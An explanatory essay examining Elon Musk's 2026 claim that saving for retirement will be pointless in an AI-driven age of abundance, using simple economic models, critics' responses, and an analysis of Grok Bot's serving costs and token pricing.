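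In TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*, Lance Ulanoff objects that the world doesn't have unlimited resources or energy. Musk said in January that humanity uses perhaps 1% of the energy it could use on Earth, and a minute fraction of what the sun gives off. That is a fair reply about the ultimate limit, but it doesn't show that people can build enough mines, power plants and robot factories by 2036. Musk himself said in the same interview that "manufacturing is very difficult".

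### What falling prices would do to savings

Musk's argument about prices is a simplified version of a textbook relationship:

**price level = money supply × how often each dollar changes hands ÷ output**

Suppose output grows tenfold, the money supply doubles, and dollars change hands as often as before. Prices would then fall to a fifth of their old level, so a $100 basket of groceries would cost $20.

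This doesn't make savings pointless. Someone with $10,000 in cash could now buy five times as much, while someone with no money couldn't buy even the $20 basket. A $10,000 debt would also be worth five times as many goods, which would make it harder to repay for a borrower who has lost their wages. Falling prices might hurt the X user with the questionable financial decisions.

Governments could stop prices from falling by issuing more money, and in January Musk expected them to try. If the money supply also grew tenfold, prices would stay the same, and people without wages would depend on the checks.

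Musk's critics disagree about how much of this is right. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepts that AI will almost certainly push prices down, but opposes the checks. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026), on the website of the basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist, says Musk's prediction of no inflation is possible but calls it "wishful thinking". Checks add to spending as soon as people cash them, so prices will rise if the checks arrive before the robots do.

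If the growth did come, the checks would be affordable. Paying $100,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $27 trillion, most of what the economy now produces in a year. If the economy were ten times as large, the same checks would take less than a tenth of its output, though Congress would still have to vote for them.

### Who gets a share

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who is about as optimistic as Musk about the technology, said in July that money wouldn't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He has warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability, and that the outcome depends on whether elected officials are willing to redistribute the gains.

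Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied basic income, doubts that people who have done well out of AI will volunteer to pay for others. Rogelberg quotes her worry that they will ask, "Why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" Andrew Yang, who ran for president on a promise of basic income, told Moonshots with Peter Diamandis (2026) that he couldn't see how the United States would get to a universal high income without a major political realignment.

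The political economists Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, argue that Musk "confuses the ability to produce with the right to access". They point out that the world can already grow enough food for everyone, yet people still starve. This is a good reply to the claim that abundance will reach everyone by itself, although a tenfold increase in output would make it much cheaper to be generous.

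Musk hasn't settled on how people would get their share. When Diamandis asked in January how a universal high income would work, he said, "it's not like I got this all figured out", and guessed that it would come mostly from falling prices. In April he proposed federal checks. By July he was suggesting that large-scale redistribution might be necessary and said he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

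Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once backed a basic income but now prefers what he calls "collective ownership". The difference matters for saving because a government can reduce basic-income payments after the next election more easily than it can take away shares that people already own.

### Why people who expect to be richer save less

Suppose, though, that everyone does get a share. Musk's conclusion then has some standard economics behind it. A medical student who expects a high salary usually borrows, because a thousand dollars means more to a student than it will to a surgeon. Economists express the general idea like this:

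**r = ρ + θg**

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate at which people have no reason to save either more or less. Impatience, ρ (rho), is how much less they value something for each year they have to wait for it, and g is the growth in their yearly spending. Finally, θ (theta) measures how much they dislike uneven spending from year to year. When θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who spends twice as much.

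The formula comes from comparing a dollar spent now with a dollar saved for a year. The saved dollar grows to 1 + r, but we divide its value by 1 + ρ for impatience and by (1 + g)^θ because the saver will be richer by then. The two choices are equally good when 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ, which for small rates is very close to the simpler sum.

The table compares ordinary growth with growth of 30% a year, which is slightly faster than Musk's forecast. It assumes a person who earns and spends $50,000 a year, with impatience of 1% and a θ of 1.

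| | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Income after 20 years | $74,300 | $9.5 million |
| Interest rate at which saving breaks even | 3% | 31% |
| $1,000 saved today at 3%, as a share of a year's income in 20 years | 2.4% | 0.02% |

Income that grows 30% a year for 20 years ends up about 190 times as large. Someone sure of that growth would be foolish to give up a vacation now to add $1,806 to an income of $9.5 million.

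But interest rates wouldn't stay at 3%. If everyone expected to be 190 times richer, they would try to save less and borrow more. Musk's boom would still depend on people saving, because companies would need huge sums for robots, chips and power plants before these could produce anything. Lenders could therefore demand much higher rates. At around 31%, saving would be worthwhile again, even for people who expected to get rich anyway.

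In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used the same relationship to infer what investors expected. They argued that long-term real interest rates would be high if markets foresaw an AI boom in the next few decades. Rates were low, so they concluded that markets didn't expect one. Their evidence predates most of the progress that Musk is talking about, and investors can be wrong. Interest rates also can't show how widely people would share the gains.

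Chow, Halperin and Mazlish added that fear of extinction should raise interest rates too, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, gives the same advice as Musk, but because of the risk of extinction rather than the prospect of abundance. VnExpress reports that he stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago, and that he puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 50%. A 50% chance over ten years is a risk of about 7% a year. Even with ordinary growth, adding that risk to impatience raises the break-even interest rate from 3% to about 10%.

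### If wages vanish and the checks don't come

Savings would still be decisive for people who don't share in the boom through wages or government payments. If robots do the work and the government sends nothing, people can consume only what their property earns or what they can sell it for, so a person with no wages and no savings would have nothing. But if someone held $10,000 in shares that grew as fast as the economy, at 30% a year, they would have $1.9 million after 20 years.

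Value Research, an Indian investment site, responds to Musk by arguing that if machines replace paid work, the only real claim on the abundance will be owning the companies that produce it. It therefore recommends that people keep buying shares every month. The logic holds if wages really do disappear, although a site for investors could be expected to recommend shares.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make a broader version of the argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). In the past, more machines made workers more productive, which raised their wages. If AI and robots can fully replace workers, more machines no longer raise wages, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines. Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality unless governments tax capital heavily.

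Schrager doubts that wages would vanish. Even if AI proves exceptional, she expects pay to rise for people who do what it can't, such as caring for the old. Musk's advice not to save would still be wrong, because retirees would have to pay those carers. Musk expects robots to look after elderly parents, but Schrager is skeptical that even the best robot nurse could replace human company.

Some things would stay scarce. Robots can build castles, but they can't put everyone's on the same hill overlooking the sea. Musk also said in January that the future currency would "essentially just be wattage". If so, power plant owners would be rich, and everyone else would have to buy power from them. Saving would still make sense, though it might mean owning part of a power plant instead of keeping money in the bank.

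Nobody knows which of these futures they will get, so the useful question is how likely the bad one has to be before saving makes sense. Take the same person on $50,000, and suppose that the boom leaves them with $5,000 a year. With θ at 1, a dollar in 20 years is worth ten times as much to them as a dollar today. If they share in the boom, it is worth 1/190 as much. A dollar saved at 3% grows to $1.81, which impatience reduces to the equivalent of $1.48. With p as the chance of being left out, the first dollar saved is worthwhile if:

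**1.48 × [10p + (1 − p) ÷ 190] > 1**

This is true when p is above about 7%. That threshold depends heavily on how much income the person would lose by being left out. If they lost only half, p would have to be above about 34%.

Musk's own odds don't settle whether saving is pointless. In March, according to Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026), he put the chance of a great future at 80% or perhaps higher, which leaves up to 20% for everything else. Bellofiore and Vertova report that in July he gave a 10% or 20% chance that AI would destroy humanity. If extinction accounts for the whole 20%, savings are useless in the bad outcome. If it accounts for half, there is a 10% chance that people survive but do badly, which is enough to justify saving in the harsher example. Even a future that is great on average could leave some people with very little.

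### Not knowing when

Schrager's main argument is that saving is a hedge against an uncertain future. If AI turns out like electricity, she argues, share prices will rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If it cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. If it disappoints, the data centers won't pay off, the market may not recover for years, and governments will struggle to fund pensions. She writes that Musk would be right about saving only if AI kills everyone.

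She goes too far there, because people who were certain of a generous income for life could also reasonably save less. But they would have to be certain of it, and Musk has moved the date several times in one year.

His argument also doesn't cover money that people may need soon. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had saved enough for three months of expenses, and fewer than half could have paid a $2,000 bill from savings. Musk's post was about the distant future, but someone who took it as general advice could run short of money long before 2036.

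For longer-term savings, stopping when Musk is wrong would do much more harm than continuing when he is right. Suppose a 45-year-old puts away $500 a month and plans to retire at 65. If they keep saving for ten years and Musk turns out to be right, they can stop then, having gone without $60,000 of spending that they will hardly miss once they are rich. If they stop for ten years and he turns out to be wrong, they will have about $110,000 less at 65, assuming a return of 4% a year after inflation. To make that up between 55 and 65, they would have to save about $1,250 a month instead of $500.

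## Whether the Grok Bot complaint contradicts the abundance claim

Wright (2026) contrasted Musk's advice about saving with his complaint about Grok Bot's costs in *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok*, a short Gizmodo article of 2 November. Critics have used the contrast to accuse him of contradicting himself, not acting on his own prediction and giving bad advice. The two posts don't contradict each other, though the advice was bad and parts of his conduct are hard to reconcile with the prediction.

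### What Gizmodo reported

Wright joked that Musk, who had just promised abundance, now found AI too expensive even for him and needed to save a little money. Musk had actually said that serving Grok Bot cost too much relative to its revenue, which is a reason for a company to cut spending or raise prices. His earlier post was about people putting money aside for later, and the joke depends on "saving" meaning either that or spending less.

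Wright wrongly dates the post about saving to Friday afternoon. Landymore had already reported it on the technology site Futurism on Thursday 29 October, and says Musk wrote it early that morning. The error probably came from Gizmodo's own first article about the post, Dellinger's *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions* (2026), which appeared on Friday afternoon. Wright's "three days later" is correct counting from Thursday.

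Wright also took Musk's complaint to mean that too few subscribers were willing to pay for Grok Bot to justify the load on xAI's servers. That is doubtful, because the number of paid weekly users had doubled in a month, to 800,000. If each subscriber paid $30 a month and used $40 worth of computing, xAI would lose $8 million a month on 800,000 subscribers and $16 million on twice as many. More subscribers would help only if each one paid more than they cost to serve, leaving a surplus for fixed costs such as training. Musk complained about the cost of serving, and xAI seems to have responded by restricting use. Both suggest that the problem was how much computing each subscriber used relative to what they paid.

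The article ends by saying it is "probably a good call for everyone to keep saving for the future." That advice is sensible, but Grok Bot's bills are one of the weaker reasons to follow it.

### Others who drew the contrast

Some of xAI's customers noticed it too. In *Grok Bot暗暗砍额度*, a Chinese report on the usage limits (黄, 2026), one X user said everything had completely changed in only three days. Another defended xAI and preferred a realistic price to a product the company had to subsidize.

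David Gerard made the contrast the theme of the column that Ghedin published. He argued that abundance was a vision for the future and could not pay bills due now. He also thought Grok Bot had grown so fast because xAI was subsidizing its tokens to attract users.

Landymore, who wrote before the complaint about Grok Bot, contrasted the advice with Musk's own fortune. He calculated that Musk could spend $100 million a day for 20 years and still have money left. That would come to $730 billion, about $138 billion less than the fortune given in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026).

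### Why the two posts are compatible

Musk's complaint doesn't contradict his abundance claim, because his post was about "the distant future" and the complaint was about what Grok Bot cost in 2026.

Dellinger quotes the X user Musk was replying to as saying that most financial decisions "won't matter in a few years anyway". Musk didn't correct that, so readers could reasonably have thought he agreed. But he wrote "distant" in his reply, so it would be unfair to hold him to the user's timetable.

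His forecast sits much less easily with selling shares. Novak (2026), in *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?*, recounts how The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, laughed when Musk said money wouldn't matter in 2036. She pointed out that SpaceX's investors probably thought it would. Suppose a company's profits grow 4% a year forever and its investors want a return of 8%. The share of its value that comes from profits more than ten years away is:

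**(1.04 ÷ 1.08)^10 = 0.69**

More than two-thirds of what those investors pay for would arrive after money had supposedly stopped mattering. SpaceX went public a month before the interview, and its investors are probably counting on even faster growth. Musk could answer that owning the robots and power plants will matter even if money doesn't. But then saving to buy shares in them would make sense for everyone else too.

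### Whether scarce AI is evidence against abundance

Even if the posts are compatible, the complaint could count against the forecast. Musk expects AI to make everything else plentiful, so AI itself has to become plentiful first. At the end of October 2026, xAI was rationing AI to paying customers.

However, computing power is scarce partly because so many people want it. Companies were renewing their contracts for SpaceX's computing power at higher rates, presumably because they expected to earn more from it than they paid. A chip shortage in 2026 would be unsurprising whether AI brings abundance by 2036 or later disappoints, since demand can grow faster than anyone can build data centers.

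Suppose someone gives Musk's forecast a 30% chance. They think a complaint like this was 70% likely if he is right and 90% likely if he is wrong. After reading it, they should lower the chance to:

**0.3 × 0.7 ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 25%**

The inputs are invented, but an event that was likely either way can't change the odds much.

The cost of agents also doesn't look like the largest obstacle. At xAI's developer prices, a 50-step agent task, such as processing a month of invoices, costs about $2.47. Running one such task a day for each of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost $243 billion a year, less than 1% of US GDP. The actual cost might be higher, because so much extra demand would raise the price of renting chips. One task a day is also much less work than a job, and software that processes invoices doesn't build houses or look after the sick.

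Supply may be the harder problem. Forlini reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy $895.4 billion worth of goods and services, nearly all of it computing and infrastructure, but still warns investors that it may not get enough. Local opposition could also delay or stop new data centers. OpenAI has begun calling them "compute campuses" and has promised to reduce the strain on local grids.

### How tokens get cheaper while the bill grows

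AI has become cheaper by one measure. In the summer of 2025, xAI charged developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4. A year later it charged $2 and $6 for Grok 4.6, according to Basenor's *Grok in August 2026* (2026), and Grok 4.7 costs the same. The price of a simple answer with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens fell from 1.35 cents to 0.7 cents. If the newer models are at least as good as Grok 4, the price of Grok 4's level of ability roughly halved in about a year.

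These are list prices, and a newer model may use more tokens for the same question. Agents also benefit less from the cut than chat does, because they use far more input tokens than output tokens, and the price of input tokens fell by only a third.

SpaceX's spending on AI, however, has risen. It spent $16.4 billion on AI in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That was 84% of the company's capital spending for the quarter, Osmonbekov reports. Some of the new capacity is for Anthropic and Google, so the figure covers more than Grok, but it shows that cheaper tokens haven't made AI cheaper to provide overall.

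The two trends are compatible because the bill depends on how much people use as well as on the price:

**total bill = price per token × tokens per user × number of users**

The table shows what serving one person for a month would cost at xAI's current developer prices and at a tenth of those prices, in line with Meta's efficiency goal.

| One person's use in a month | Tokens | Cost at current prices | Cost at a tenth of the price |
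|---|---|---|---|
| 30 simple questions | 75,000 | $0.21 | $0.02 |
| The same, plus one 50-step agent task | 4.3 million | $2.68 | $0.27 |
| The same, plus four agent tasks | 16.9 million | $10.09 | $1.01 |
| The same, plus an agent task every day | 126 million | $74.31 | $7.43 |

Suppose someone only asks questions this year, and next year also gives an agent one job a month. Even though every token costs 90% less, the monthly bill rises from 21 cents to 27 cents. With a job every day, it rises to $7.43, about 35 times this year's bill.

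This has already happened at some companies. Uber encouraged its employees to use as much AI as possible and later cut back, and Tesla followed the same pattern with its $200 weekly limit on AI spending, according to the Miami Herald.

Gerard makes a similar point about AI companies' customers, whose bills keep rising although tokens are cheaper. He adds that companies now use hundreds or thousands of times more tokens per query for only slightly better results. He understates the improvement, because an agent can use those tokens to process a month of invoices, which a chatbot couldn't do in one reply.

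### What would have to change

For Grok Bot to break even at its present fees, the cost of a task has to fall faster than the number of tasks per subscriber rises. At a tenth of today's developer prices, the $30 plan would cover 121 of the 50-step tasks a month, or about four a day. A subscriber who uses the agent for occasional errands would then be profitable. But an agent that works in the background all day could easily do more than four tasks, and Musk has said that people are using Grok Bot more each week.

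xAI can cut some waste. On 31 August, Musk said that automatic token optimization was coming "soon" to Grok Bot, according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Is Getting Cheaper* (2026), but he gave no date, and two months later he was explaining why subscribers had run out. Users can help too. In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, one participant advises starting a new chat for each task, so that the agent has less to reread. The saving can be large. In the invoice example, two separate 25-step tasks would make the model read 2.3 million tokens, compared with 4.2 million for a single run of 50 steps.

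The other option is to charge more. A user quoted by 黄 suggested renting Grok Bot to small businesses for $12 an hour, like an employee, with its own computer, email address and phone number. Renting it for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, would bring in $1,920, 64 times the monthly price of the cheapest plan that includes Grok Bot. At developer prices, $12 would pay for almost five 50-step tasks an hour. If businesses would pay that, Grok Bot could be very profitable, but it would be far from abundant for anyone who couldn't afford it.

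### Whether Musk lives by his prediction

The charge of hypocrisy concerns what Musk does with his own money, so Grok Bot's costs have little bearing on it. Dellinger asks whether Musk acts like someone who expects abundance, and points to Musk's court fight for a Tesla pay package worth $139 billion. Dellinger also notes that Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, whose aims included shrinking the national debt. In October 2026 Musk said that only AI and robots could solve the debt problem. Dellinger allows that Musk may have changed his mind, which wouldn't be hypocrisy.

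His fortune is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of it is shares in his own companies, and it fell sharply when SpaceX's share price dropped by about half from its peak. Those shares also give him control of the companies, which he might want to keep if he believes that SpaceX and Tesla will bring about abundance.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, proposed a better test on 27 July. If money won't matter in 2036, he wrote, Musk should pledge to give his fortune, which Acemoglu estimated at about $1 trillion, to charity by then. Musk answered, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" but gave no details. InternetUA's *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026) reports that he has also promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States, and that nobody knows whether he will keep the promise. That promise is odd if he thinks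 savings will be worthless, because a share is a form of saving.

Waiting until 2036 would also make little sense on Musk's own view. If everyone will be rich by then, a donation will do far more good now, while people are still poor. His giving doesn't reflect that. The Musk Foundation gave away about $474 million in 2024, roughly $370 million of it to an organization he founded to run schools in Texas, according to 孙 (2026), in *诺奖得主挑战马斯克*. Landymore reports that in 2023 the foundation fell $421 million short of the minimum it was supposed to give.

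Musk's defense is that his businesses are a form of charity. If he sincerely believes they will end poverty, he can put his money into them without being a hypocrite. The belief is convenient because it requires him to give up nothing, but his conduct doesn't prove he is insincere. A binding pledge with a date would be much better evidence of his sincerity.

### Who pays if he is wrong

Whatever Musk believes, other people may act on his advice. IBTimes UK reports that seven financial and technology experts responded by telling workers to keep planning for retirement. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk szerint teljesen felesleges félrerakni a pénzünket*, a Hungarian article, compares his attitude to that of technology enthusiasts who happily smoke because they expect AI to cure cancer soon. The comparison is harsh but apt, because in both cases the expected help from AI may come too late.

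The user Musk was replying to had warned others not to be "totally reckless", but Musk's reply contained no such warning. Someone who stopped saving for ten years on his advice could reach retirement badly short of money, while Musk, as Dellinger points out, would lose nothing by being wrong.
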